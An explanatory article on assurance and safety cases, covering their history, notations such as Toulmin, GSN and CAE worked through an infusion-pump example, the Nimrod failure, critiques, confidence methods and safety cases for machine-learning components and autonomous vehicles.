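# Assurance cases and their use for AI systems

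## What an assurance case is and how it is written

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. The system may be a nuclear reactor, a railway, a car's braking software or an AI model. The property is usually safety, and a case whose top claim is that a system is acceptably safe is called a safety case. British regulators first required such cases as a condition of operating hazardous plants, and other industries then adopted them. Since 2024, AI developers and government researchers have been experimenting with them for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available.

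Every assurance case has three parts. A claim is a true-or-false statement that the reader is meant to accept. Evidence is the tangible material that supports the claim, such as test logs, design documents and field records. The argument is the reasoning that *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, an official guidance page from the UK Ministry of Defence, describes as the link between the documented evidence and the claim it is meant to satisfy.

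A test report lacks that link. It may accurately record that a medical pump shut itself off in all of 3,000 bench trials without giving any reason why that result should hold on a hospital ward. With a compliance checklist, the manufacturer ticks off requirements that a regulator wrote, so any hazard the regulator overlooked goes unexamined. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) contrasts this with goal-based regulation, where the regulator sets the goal and the manufacturer or operator has to demonstrate that the system meets it, usually with a safety case.

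A risk assessment is the closest thing to an assurance case. Engineers identify hazards (potential sources of harm), estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and choose controls. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats this work as the basis of a safety case, which must then use it to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Even a long and careful list of hazards may give no reason to believe that it is complete.

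"Acceptably safe" needs a standard because nobody can promise zero accidents. British practice takes its standard from a 1949 court case over the death of a National Coal Board employee. As Sujan and colleagues explain, an operator must reduce a risk unless the money and effort required would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Some risks are too great to accept at all, and others are too small to need reducing. For risks in between, the operator must show that further reduction is impracticable, and much of the work in a British safety case goes into showing this.

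### From reactor licences to a general standard

The form began with a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957. Parliament responded with the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, revised in 1965, which set up licensing and with it the duty to produce a safety case. Histories usually date the safety case from the 1965 Act. It became widely known after explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry reported in 1990, and the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 turned its central recommendation into law. Cullen wanted the case first to assure the operators themselves that they had been systematic about safety, and second to satisfy the regulator.

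Other sectors followed. In defence, the 1996 issue of the Ministry of Defence's Standard 00-56 made safety cases an essential part of buying equipment. The best-known example of a bad safety case was later written for a military aircraft and is the subject of the Nimrod Review. Safety case regulations for the railways came in 1994, during privatisation and after fatal accidents at King's Cross and Clapham. In aviation, air traffic services write safety cases, but aircraft certification does not require them. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) reports that some operators write them without being legally required to. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked makers of infusion pumps for safety cases.

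Industries adopted safety cases because writing the reasoning down seemed plainly better than leaving it implicit. Sujan and colleagues reviewed six British industries and found that none had adopted them on the basis of measured results.

By the 2000s each sector had its own vocabulary, and the international standard ISO/IEC 15026-2 was an attempt at a common one. Its first edition, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2011), also widened the subject beyond safety to cases about reliability, maintainability, human factors, operability and security, and its text applies to any property of a system or product.

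The first edition names five components: claims, arguments, evidence, justifications and assumptions. An explanatory figure in the text, which IEEE (2011) adopted unchanged, puts the structure in mathematical form. An assurance case is a quadruple

a = (c, j, es, g)

where c is a claim, j a justification for having chosen that claim, es a finite set of evidence, and g an argument, that is, a reason why the truth of c follows from es. The justification and the argument are easy to confuse. One explains why overdose is the thing worth making a claim about, the other why the claim about overdose is true. Evidence has a definition of its own:

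E = F + D + O + C + A

A piece of evidence may be a fact (F), a datum (D), an object (O), a claim (C) or another whole assurance case (A). The definition is recursive, so a pump manufacturer can use a battery supplier's complete case as one item of evidence. A bare claim used as evidence is an assumption, because nobody has yet given a reason for it inside the case. Further rules require every claim to have support and forbid any component from supporting itself, directly or through a chain of other components.

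The 2011 edition sets requirements for the form of an assurance case but not for the quality of its contents, so a case with weak evidence conforms as long as every part is present and correctly connected. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), which replaced it, has the same limit, although it defines an assurance case more strictly, as an artefact that gives a "convincing and sound argument". A note explains that a sound argument is valid and has only true premises. Checking the structure of a case cannot establish that its premises are true, so in practice the definition describes what the writer should aim for, and the reader still has to judge whether the writer achieved it.

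The 2022 edition describes a case as a record with three fields. The main field holds the top claim and its support, the evidence field holds the evidence items, and the report field holds a narrative introduction for people who will not read the rest. Below these fields, it defines types for context, evidence, claims, inferences, supported claims and arguments, and the narrative introduction. Each evidence item must include its scope, uncertainty and assumptions along with the artefact itself. A placeholder called an "undeveloped argument" marks a gap, and a case that still contains one in its main field is incomplete.

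### One pump, argued in Toulmin's terms

All the notations are based on a model from philosophy. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed that practical arguments have six parts, whereas a textbook syllogism has only premises and a conclusion.

The manufacturer of an infusion pump might want to claim that the pump will not deliver a dangerous overdose. The pump is a bedside machine that pushes a drug from a bag into a patient's vein at a rate the nurse sets. In this example, which uses invented figures, the drug is morphine at 1 milligram per millilitre, the hospital considers it dangerous to deliver more than 2 milligrams above the prescribed dose in any hour, and a separate sensor cuts the flow if the motor runs too fast.

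| Toulmin's part | What it does | The pump |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States the conclusion | A runaway motor will not cause a dangerous overdose |
| Data | Gives the facts to start from | In 3,000 trials with a forced motor fault, the sensor stopped the flow within three seconds every time |
| Warrant | Licenses the step from data to claim | A pump that stops within three seconds cannot deliver a dangerous amount |
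| Backing | Supports the warrant | At full speed the pump moves 1,200 millilitres an hour, so three seconds deliver 1 millilitre, or 1 milligram of morphine |
| Qualifier | States how strongly the claim holds | With 95% confidence, the sensor fails in fewer than one motor fault in 1,000 |
| Rebuttal | Names conditions that would defeat the claim | Unless the pharmacy supplied a stronger solution, or one fault disables both motor control and sensor |

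The qualifier comes from a calculation. If the sensor failed with probability p at each fault, the chance of 3,000 trials without a failure would be (1 − p)^3000, which drops below 5% once p exceeds roughly one in 1,000. The reasoning holds only if the trials are independent and their faults resemble those that occur in real use.

Toulmin's layout shows doubt well because the rebuttal has its own box, and it is easy to see when that box is empty. (Later writers on assurance call a specific reason for doubt a defeater.) The layout is hard to use for large arguments because the table covers only one step about one cause. An overdose can also happen when someone takes the tubing out of the pump and the drug runs out of the bag by gravity, or when a nurse types 50 instead of 5.0. Each of these causes needs its own six parts, and the three conclusions then become data for a fourth argument about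 overdoses in general. A real case has hundreds of such steps. Engineers at the University of York had this sort of problem with Toulmin's scheme in the early 1990s and drew up a notation for whole hierarchies of arguments.

### The pump in Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, has six basic elements. A goal is a claim. A strategy describes how a goal breaks down into smaller goals. A solution points to an item of evidence. Context fixes the meaning or scope of a statement, a justification gives the rationale for a choice, and an assumption is, in the words of Astah's *Model Elements in GSN*, a manual for a drawing tool, an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Two kinds of arrow join them: SupportedBy carries the argument downwards, and InContextOf attaches context, justifications and assumptions at the side. A GSN case is normally a diagram, but an indented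 list can carry the same content:

- Goal G1: The pump will not deliver a dangerous overdose on a general adult ward.
  - Context C1: "Dangerous" means more than 2 milligrams of morphine above the prescribed dose in any hour.
  - Strategy S1: Argue over each cause of overdose in the hazard analysis.
    - Justification J1: Each cause has its own safeguard, so engineers can test the causes separately.
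    - Assumption A1: The hazard analysis lists every credible cause.
    - Goal G2: A runaway motor will not cause a dangerous overdose.
      - Solution Sn1: Log of the 3,000 motor-fault trials.
    - Goal G3: Drug will not run freely from the bag when a nurse removes the tubing.
      - Solution Sn2: Test report on the automatic clamp.
    - Goal G4: A keying mistake will not set a dangerous rate.
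      - Solution Sn3: Study of nurses programming the pump with its dose limits switched on.

SupportedBy arrows run from G1 to S1, from S1 to the three lower goals, and from each of those goals to its solution. InContextOf arrows lead to C1, J1 and A1. The rules in Astah's manual allow a strategy to lead to goals but never directly to a solution, so evidence must always support a particular true-or-false statement. A writer therefore cannot just group test reports under the heading "testing" without stating what they are meant to prove.

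The whole case now fits on one page. A reviewer can see that G2, G3 and G4 support the top goal, G1, and that the step from them to G1 depends on A1. If overdoses have a fourth cause, G1 may be false even if G2, G3 and G4 are all true. Toulmin's backing gave the arithmetic that turned three seconds into 1 milligram, but here only an arrow joins Sn1 to G2. A careful author would add a goal for the arithmetic, but the notation doesn't require it. The six basic elements also include none for the qualifier or the rebuttal.

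A working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional body, maintains the notation. The SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the third version of the notation.

### The pump in Claims, Arguments, Evidence

Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), from the London firm Adelard, has only the three elements in its name. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, a 2026 paper, attributes its appeal in safety-critical industries to simplicity and traceability. Three elements leave an author much freedom, which Adelard's engineers later narrowed by defining five standard kinds of argument step. For each step, the author must write a separate claim, called a side-claim, stating an assumption that must hold for the step to work.

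| Step | What it does | The pump | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Replaces a vague claim with a precise one | "No dangerous overdose" becomes "never more than 2 milligrams above the prescribed dose in any hour" | 2 milligrams is the right limit for every patient on these wards |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into claims about parts | Overdose splits into runaway motor, free flow and keying mistake | There is no fourth cause, and the three do not combine into something worse |
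| Calculation | Derives one quantity from others | Flow rate × cut-off time × concentration = 1 milligram | The formula leaves nothing out, such as fluid under pressure in the tubing |
| Substitution | Moves a claim from one object to another that is equivalent to it | From the pumps on the test bench to the pumps on the ward | Production pumps match the tested ones in every respect that affects cut-off |
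| Evidence incorporation | Attaches evidence to a claim that it directly shows | The log shows that the tested pumps cut off within three seconds in every trial | The log is genuine and complete |

The substitution step is the most instructive because neither of the earlier versions included it. Both drew conclusions about a ward from trials on a bench without stating why the trials applied there. Once the side-claim is written down, an engineer can ask whether the bench pumps had new batteries or an earlier release of the software. In Toulmin's terms, a side-claim is all or part of a warrant, and somebody has to defend it in turn. The disadvantage is length, since one branch of a toy example takes five steps, each with a further claim that needs support.

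The choice of notation affects which omissions a reader will notice. Toulmin's scheme shows when a rebuttal is missing, GSN shows when a goal has nothing beneath it, and CAE with its standard steps shows when nobody has defended an inference, but none of them shows when a statement is false.

Writers of assurance cases seldom start from scratch. They can use an argument pattern, which is a reusable fragment of argument with placeholders for the details. Tim Kelly developed the idea for GSN in his doctoral work at York in the 1990s. The main step in the pump's case follows a very common pattern: {system} is acceptably safe because {safeguard} controls each {hazard} in {hazard analysis}. The same pattern fits a ventilator, but it assumes that the hazard analysis is complete. The author has to justify that assumption separately for the ventilator, or the new case will lack support for its conclusion.

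### A test of the generalization: security

If assurance cases can be written for any property, they should work for security, which is where engineers have tried hardest to extend them. A security assurance case has the same structure as a safety case, with a top claim that the system is acceptably secure. However, the harm comes from an attacker, who may study the test report and look for a way around it, rather than from a fault such as a worn clamp.

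Suppose the pump is on the hospital network, and a flaw in its software lets one particular eight-byte message set the maximum rate and switch off the sensor. If messages were corrupted only by chance, this one would appear about once in 2^64 (18 billion billion) corrupted messages. A safety engineer could reasonably ignore that risk, but an attacker who has read the software can send the message on the first try. Years of trouble-free use on thousands of wards are strong evidence about random faults but almost no evidence about this flaw, because nobody was sending the message then.

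The evidence for the network software can also go out of date faster than the evidence for the clamp. Under the 2022 edition of the standard, a case is expected to change along with the system, its surroundings and its use. The clamp's part of the case might need revising with each new design, while a newly published flaw in the network software can undo a claim that was well supported the day before, even though the pump itself has not changed. The side-claim behind the decomposition is also harder to support, because the list now has to cover every route that an inventive attacker might find.

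In *From Safety Cases to Security Cases*, Hawkins, Alexander and Kelly (2017) found that assurance cases were widely used for safety but not for security, where there was some guidance and a few promising experiments. They concluded that the differences between the two fields affect how an author should build a security case but do not appear insurmountable. This is a judgement about feasibility, and little research is available to test it.

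*Security Assurance Cases* (Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato, 2020), the first systematic review of the subject, narrowed 8,440 search results from January 2019 to only 51 papers. GSN was the most common notation, used in 26 papers, against nine for CAE. The most popular way to split the top claim was by the results of a threat, vulnerability, asset or risk analysis. This is the pump's cause-by-cause strategy applied to security, so the form transfers easily, at least on paper.

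The methods for building security cases were weak on evidence. Only four of the 26 concentrated on it, and five of the 16 that covered complete cases gave no examples of evidence. The methods also lacked ways to check whether an argument covered all the relevant security claims, or whether the evidence was sufficient. Thirty-six papers included some test of their proposals, but 21 of those tests were worked illustrations, 11 were industrial case studies, and only five used outside validators. Mohamad and colleagues found no paper that opposed security cases or reported a failed trial. They treat this as a possible sign of publication bias, and with so few independent tests, the lack of negative reports is weak evidence that security cases work.

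Regulation has moved ahead of that research. The automotive security standard ISO/SAE 21434 requires a cybersecurity case for road vehicles, for which ISO 26262 already required safety cases. Mohamad (2023), in *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains*, counted thirteen regulations, standards and best-practice documents across markets such as the EU, the US and China that explicitly or implicitly require security cases, or suggest them as a way to comply. The thesis also proposes a method, CASCADE, that starts from the assets an attacker would want and builds quality checks into the case. Security experts at a large vehicle manufacturer judged that it suited their way of working, which is encouraging for adoption but does not show whether it makes vehicles harder to attack. Mohamad also found that the obstacles to handling security evidence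 in safety-critical companies were mostly organisational. Individual teams produced evidence for their own part of the product, and the companies had no overall framework for combining it.

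## When an assurance case justifies confidence

An assurance case can have every part in place and still be wrong. The best-documented example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that entered service with the Royal Air Force in 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had reached a hot-air duct in a bay the crew could not get to. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, and much of his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concerns the safety case, which was completed the year before the fire.

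### How the Nimrod case failed

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the work, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to figures that Pennington quotes in *Normalisation of Deviance*.

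Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open", many of them with only a vague recommendation for further work, and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire starting at the hot-air duct, was both open and unclassified. The company deliberately kept the scale of these gaps from its customer at handover meetings in 2004. QinetiQ's staff signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports, and the project team later rated H73 as tolerable.

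Other parts of the case were false. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* describes them. It is published by the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), the regulator that the ministry set up after the review. The case stated that the bay had a fire detection and suppression system, but it had neither. It also stated that the hot duct was in use only while the engines started, although crews ran it throughout the flight for air conditioning. It put the likelihood of a leak from a fuel coupling at once in a million flying hours, but in-service records showed that leaks happened far more often. Mechanics or aircrew could have corrected all of this, but nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, helped write the case, and very few people there knew that it existed.

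The fuel probably overflowed through a valve during air-to-air refuelling and ran back along the fuselage to a duct. Both parts were working as designed, and tests of each might have found no fault, because the danger came from where the parts were positioned. To find it, someone had to ask how the aircraft could catch fire when none of its parts had failed. The people involved thought the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, so they treated the safety case as a record of what they already believed.

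Haddon-Cave thought that a careful safety case would have exposed the fire risk and saved the aircraft, and in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) he still called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended that the armed services write their own cases with help from aircrew and mechanics, keep them short and stop outsourcing them to industry. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that writers would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. He defined a risk case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed" to a level as low as reasonably practicable.

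According to its replies in the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, the ministry accepted every recommendation on risk cases except the change of name, which it said would cause confusion. It accepted two of them only "in principle", because manufacturers would still supply the initial design safety case. For military aviation, it also accepted the new definition. The disagreement was therefore much narrower than Feakins and colleagues suggest when they describe risk cases as a method that the ministry reviewed and rejected. It is harder to tell whether the cases improved. The audit panel did not examine in detail whether they had become shorter, and according to the MAA's manual, too many are still stores of evidence with nothing to connect the evidence to the claim.

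### Leveson's objection and the replies to it

Haddon-Cave mostly blamed how people wrote safety cases. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks the task itself is partly at fault. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) reserves the term "safety case" for an argument for why a system is safe, and her objection depends on that definition.

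Her argument begins with confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one has set out to show. An engineer whose job is to show that the infusion pump is safe will turn to the 3,000 clean trials before the ward report of a pump that kept running. The regulator, who reads the evidence in the author's order and terms, may then adopt the same bias.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, accept that this risk is credible, although all three work at York, where much of the method originated. Other engineers doubt that it is unique to safety cases. On a system-safety mailing list, Ladkin (2014) asked why engineers who approve civil aviation designs do not suffer from it too, since they also judge evidence from a company that wants a favourable answer. A post in a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, adds that some companies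 present the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and reports no sign of systematic bias. These are only impressions from experienced people, but they expose a gap in Leveson's argument. It requires the bias to be worse under safety cases than under the alternatives, and no one has measured it under either.

The next premise is that designers already try to build safe systems and to satisfy themselves that they have succeeded, so a separate analysis by safety engineers adds something only if they look instead for ways the system could fail.

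Defenders of safety cases agree, and reply that this search happens in the hazard analysis, on which the case is based. Habli and colleagues also deny that engineers always wait until the design is finished to write safety cases. Tim Kelly warned in 2008 that a safety case regime needs people skilled at attacking cases as well as people skilled at writing them. This all describes good practice accurately, but the Nimrod case had both a hazard analysis and an independent adviser, and neither produced a serious challenge. Haddon-Cave came close to Leveson's view when he complained that authors argued that an aircraft was safe instead of examining why hazards might make it unsafe.

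Her last premise is that nobody has good evidence that safety cases work. She also wrote that some industries using them, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement", and it is the weakest part of her argument. Offshore production is dangerous with or without safety cases, and Britain imposed them on the industry because of Piper Alpha, so comparing its accident rate with another industry's is weak evidence of the cases' effect. Nimrod is ambiguous evidence for similar reasons. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* says the inquiry found that the use of safety cases was a major contributor to the accident, but omits Haddon-Cave's view that a competent safety case would have prevented it. Her more modest claim, that good evidence is missing, has held up well.

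### What the studies have measured

Habli and colleagues call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". The main work they found was a 2017 study for NASA by David Rinehart and colleagues, who reviewed the literature and interviewed practitioners. The study produced seven claims, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and offer an efficient route to certification. But the interviewees were reporting on their own work, and the literature contained very little systematic measurement. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) is based on interviews with nine practitioners and safety experts, so it can describe their experience of the method but cannot establish whether it prevents deaths. They generally found the cases helpful for communicating about safety, and complained of poor tools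 and a shortage of experienced staff.

Nobody appears to have compared accident rates in otherwise similar systems with and without safety cases. Such a comparison is hard to make because companies rarely publish their cases, serious accidents are rare, and senior managers are unlikely to pay to assure the same system twice. Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety activities lack this evidence too, so it is more useful to ask whether safety cases are better than the alternatives. They also think it very unlikely that safety cases have no effect, because safety cases at least use money that could have gone to other safety work.

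The evidence on reviewers is almost as thin. In 2006 William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues found fallacies in three real safety arguments and compiled a list of common errors for other reviewers. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has also found recurring faults in the cases that companies submit, including assertions in place of arguments and unidentified major hazards. Careful readers can therefore find flaws in a written argument, but there seems to be no sizeable controlled experiment on whether they find more flaws than they would with the same evidence and no argument, or whether a diagram helps them more than prose. Diagrams may even do harm. Kelly thought that elaborate charts "dazzled" people into overconfidence. His example was a box stating that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated, with an arrow to the hazard log. In the Nimrod's hazard log, 40% of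 the entries were open.

### Building the doubts into the case

One way to keep assurance case authors from looking only for support is to make them write down the reasons they might be wrong. *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), by John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, describes a method for doing this. Confidence in a claim grows as engineers identify these reasons, called defeaters, and eliminate them. A thousand more successful trials add no confidence if the same defeaters remain.

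They classify defeaters by what each one attacks. The table applies this classification to the claim about a runaway pump motor and the log of 3,000 trials that supports it.

| Defeater | What it attacks | On the pump | What could eliminate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim: here is a way for it to be false | A power surge makes the motor run away and destroys the sensor too | Surge tests, or a separate power supply for the sensor |
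| Undermining | The evidence: here is a reason not to trust it | The test rig recorded the stop command, not the actual flow | A repeat of some trials with the delivered fluid on a scale |
| Undercutting | The inference: the evidence may be good and the claim may still not follow | The bench pumps had new batteries and the ward pumps have old ones | Trials with worn batteries |

The undercutting defeater is the easiest to miss. It gives a reason why even an accurate log might be weak evidence about the hospital's own pumps, without giving any reason to think that the pump is dangerous or the log is inaccurate.

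Goodenough and colleagues record how many of a claim's defeaters have been eliminated, out of the total identified. If the engineers have eliminated two of these three defeaters, the claim is scored 2|3. This is not a probability of two-thirds, because the remaining doubt might be trivial or might invalidate the whole case. The notation comes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who called this kind of reasoning Baconian, after Francis Bacon. Its main advantage is that it keeps unfinished work visible. An open hazard is an uneliminated defeater, so H73 would have appeared in the Nimrod argument as an unanswered objection to the top claim.

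Eliminative argumentation gives people a place to record doubts but doesn't ensure that they look for them, and the total includes only the doubts that someone thought of. A lazy team that lists one defeater and eliminates it therefore reaches 1|1, which looks better than the 18|20 of a diligent team that lists 20 and eliminates 18.

Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and John Rushby of SRI International, an American research institute, address when to stop looking for reasons to doubt a case. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020) and later papers, they propose that a case should be indefeasible, a standard from the theory of knowledge. A justified belief is indefeasible if no further truth would overturn its justification.

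Truth and evidence are not enough to justify confidence. Suppose the pump is safe and the log shows 3,000 stops, but the flow meter on the rig had jammed at zero before the first trial. The engineers have a true belief and what looks like excellent evidence for it, but they are right by luck, because the meter would also have shown zero for a lethal pump. If they learned that the meter had jammed, they would lose their reason for believing the claim.

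Nobody can check a case against every fact in the world, so in practice the standard applies to the search for defeaters. Its authors must search thoroughly enough that they can think of no credible new information that would change the decision. They must answer each defeater they find or record it as a residual doubt, with a reason for accepting the risk.

Bloomfield and Rushby support this with stricter rules for the argument. As far as possible, each step must be deductive, so that if the subclaims and side-claims are true, the conclusion must be true. Reviewers can then trace any doubt to a side-claim or the evidence, rather than to the inference between claims. Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how well each piece of evidence distinguishes between the claim being true and being false. If the pump's sensor failed once in 10,000 faults, a run of 3,000 clean trials would have about a 74%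 chance. If it failed once in 1,000, the chance would be about 5%. The clean run is therefore some 15 times as likely with the better sensor, which makes it good evidence for choosing between those two rates. A certificate that the factory keeps tidy records would be about equally likely at either rate, so it barely helps to distinguish them.

Indefeasibility is still a judgement that people make about their own search. The Nimrod team might have said sincerely that no new information would change their minds. The standard would have helped only if someone with the time, knowledge and independence to disagree had tested that claim. No controlled evidence shows that cases written in either of these ways miss fewer hazards than ordinary ones.

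### How far numbers can help

It would be convenient to replace such judgements with a figure. Suppose that a top claim needs ten subclaims, all of them necessary, and the engineers are 95% sure of each. If the subclaims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

so ten comfortable-looking numbers give a top claim that is wrong two times in five. Independence is also a strong assumption. Without it, all that anyone can guarantee is

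1 − (10 × 0.05) = 0.50

This floor applies when no two subclaims can be false at once, so that their 5% chances of being false add up. If the ten subclaims are always either all true or all false, the answer is 95%. Choosing a figure between 50% and 95% requires knowledge of how the errors are related, which engineers seldom have. To guarantee 95% for the top claim without that knowledge, they would need 99.5% for each subclaim. With 20 subclaims at 95% the floor is zero, and real cases have hundreds of steps. The sum also leaves out any doubt about whether the ten subclaims are sufficient to establish the top claim.

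Numbers are more useful for lower-level claims that rest on repeated trials. The pump's bound of one failure in 1,000 faults is an example of a general rule. If n trials produce no failures, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This bound comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 5% and solving for the failure rate p, which gives roughly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is over many uses, not the probability that this particular pump is safe, so engineers should not use it as that probability in the multiplication above.

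The rule makes rare failures very expensive to rule out. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied it to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet was no worse, its operator would need

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The calculation also assumes that the test miles resemble the miles of later use and that the software stays the same throughout, although developers change it constantly. For civil airliners, where the usual target for a catastrophic failure is less than one in a billion flying hours, the rule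 asks for three billion clean hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Test results can set a limit on a failure rate, but for the most serious failures the limit is usually too loose to carry a case without arguments about the design.

Researchers have tried to combine both kinds of support and calculate one confidence figure for a whole argument. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve such proposals in a 2017 study. Five used Bayesian networks, which link claims through tables of conditional probabilities, and five used Dempster–Shafer theory, which tracks belief, disbelief and ignorance separately, or something similar. The inventors had typically supported their methods with one worked example that gave a plausible answer, rather than with an experiment or a comparison with past systems. Graydon and Holloway changed those examples and found that all twelve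 methods could give implausible answers.

A simple averaging rule, simpler than any of the twelve, shows how that can happen. Suppose that a pump can overdose a patient in ten ways, and the engineers are 99% confident that they have controlled nine of them. The tenth is free flow from the bag, which they score at zero because the clamp failed its test. The average is still 89%, even though everyone knows the pump is dangerous. Using the lowest score instead would catch the broken clamp, but it would rate a pump with one weak safeguard the same as a pump with ten. Graydon and Holloway concluded that quantitative methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

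## Arguments that an AI system is safe

Engineers can write down what an infusion pump must do before they build it. They cannot do this fully for software that recognises pedestrians, because pedestrians can appear in too many ways to list, such as crouching, carrying a ladder or half hidden by a bin. Developers instead train a model on labelled images, which partly serve as the specification. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and what the written requirements state. This gap matters most for rare events such as accidents, which training images may barely cover.

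### A pedestrian detector in six stages

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building the safety case of a learned component while developers build the component. Each of its six stages produces evidence and a fragment of argument in GSN. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) is a complete example, published with its code and data. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When its radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. An anomaly detector then rejects images unlike the training data.

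| AMLAS stage | What SMIRK's developers did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Limited use to rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian; named two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for no reason | Descriptions of the system and its surroundings; safety requirements for the component |
| 2. Requirements | Turned "recognise pedestrians" into figures, such as detecting 93% within 80 metres and missing at most 7% within 50 metres | Requirements for the model; results of validating them |
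| 3. Data | Simulated 4,928 scenes with pedestrians and 100 with cones, cubes and other shapes | Data requirements and their justification; separate development, test and verification data; generation log; validation results |
| 4. Learning | Trained the network and chose how confident it must be to report a pedestrian | Trained model; development log; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Had engineers from outside the development team test the model on 208,884 new images | Verification log and results |
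| 6. Deployment | Ran the whole braking system through 38 simulated scenarios | Integration test results; log of erroneous behaviour |

The 93% figure came from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that it suited SMIRK, first in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests. Missing one image in fourteen matters less because the camera takes ten images a second and a further requirement limits repeated misses. The tests show that the system worked with this figure, but someone must argue separately that the remaining risk is acceptable.

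A component can meet its requirements on average and still get much worse at detecting one type of pedestrian, as happened when the anomaly detector was added. In internal tests the network alone gave false detections in 0.42% of images, four times the limit, and the anomaly detector cut this to 0.012%. On the verification images it again removed most false detections, but it raised the share of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%, still under the 7% limit. The only adult man in these images was a construction worker, a job that often puts people on roads. The system's misses of this man rose from 54 to 2,600, while its misses of the only woman rose from 74 to 87.

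In the final stage, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and ignored the shapes in the other 13. It still hit two pedestrians. One started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres a second, which left almost no time to slow down. The detector had met all its requirements, much as the Nimrod's valve and duct had worked as designed. AMLAS covers only the learned component and explicitly assumes that the requirements passed down from the wider system are correct.

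The 25 successes are also weak evidence of how rarely the system would fail. Even if they were a random sample, the 3/n rule would only put the failure rate below about 12%, and the developers had picked them to cover pairs of conditions. The simulator also contains only what a script put there, so SMIRK's tests with objects other than pedestrians used a few geometric shapes. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the value of their negative examples. The system might respond differently to a deer or a life-size poster of a person.

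### Safety cases for whole vehicles

UL 4600, a standard that the American organisation UL first published in 2020, requires a safety case covering an entire autonomous vehicle but does not set pass marks for driving. Developers must keep checking the case through safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds attached to particular claims. If a measurement crosses its threshold in service, the claim is false.

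The developer of a road-going version of SMIRK might claim, for example, that it brakes unnecessarily less than once per 100,000 kilometres. If the fleet's logs showed an average of three such events over that distance, the developer would have to withdraw or revise the claim, even if nobody had been hurt. An indicator like this could have exposed the Nimrod case's mistaken figure for fuel leaks. Indicators are less useful for very rare harms, because a fleet may have to drive hundreds of millions of miles before its logs give a reliable estimate of the rate.

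Aurora, an American company that develops self-driving lorries, published the framework of its safety case in 2021. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicle is proficient in normal driving, fails safely, improves continuously and is resilient to misuse and unavoidable events, and the company is trustworthy. Outsiders can use the framework to look for missing claims, but without the underlying evidence they cannot judge whether the claims are true.

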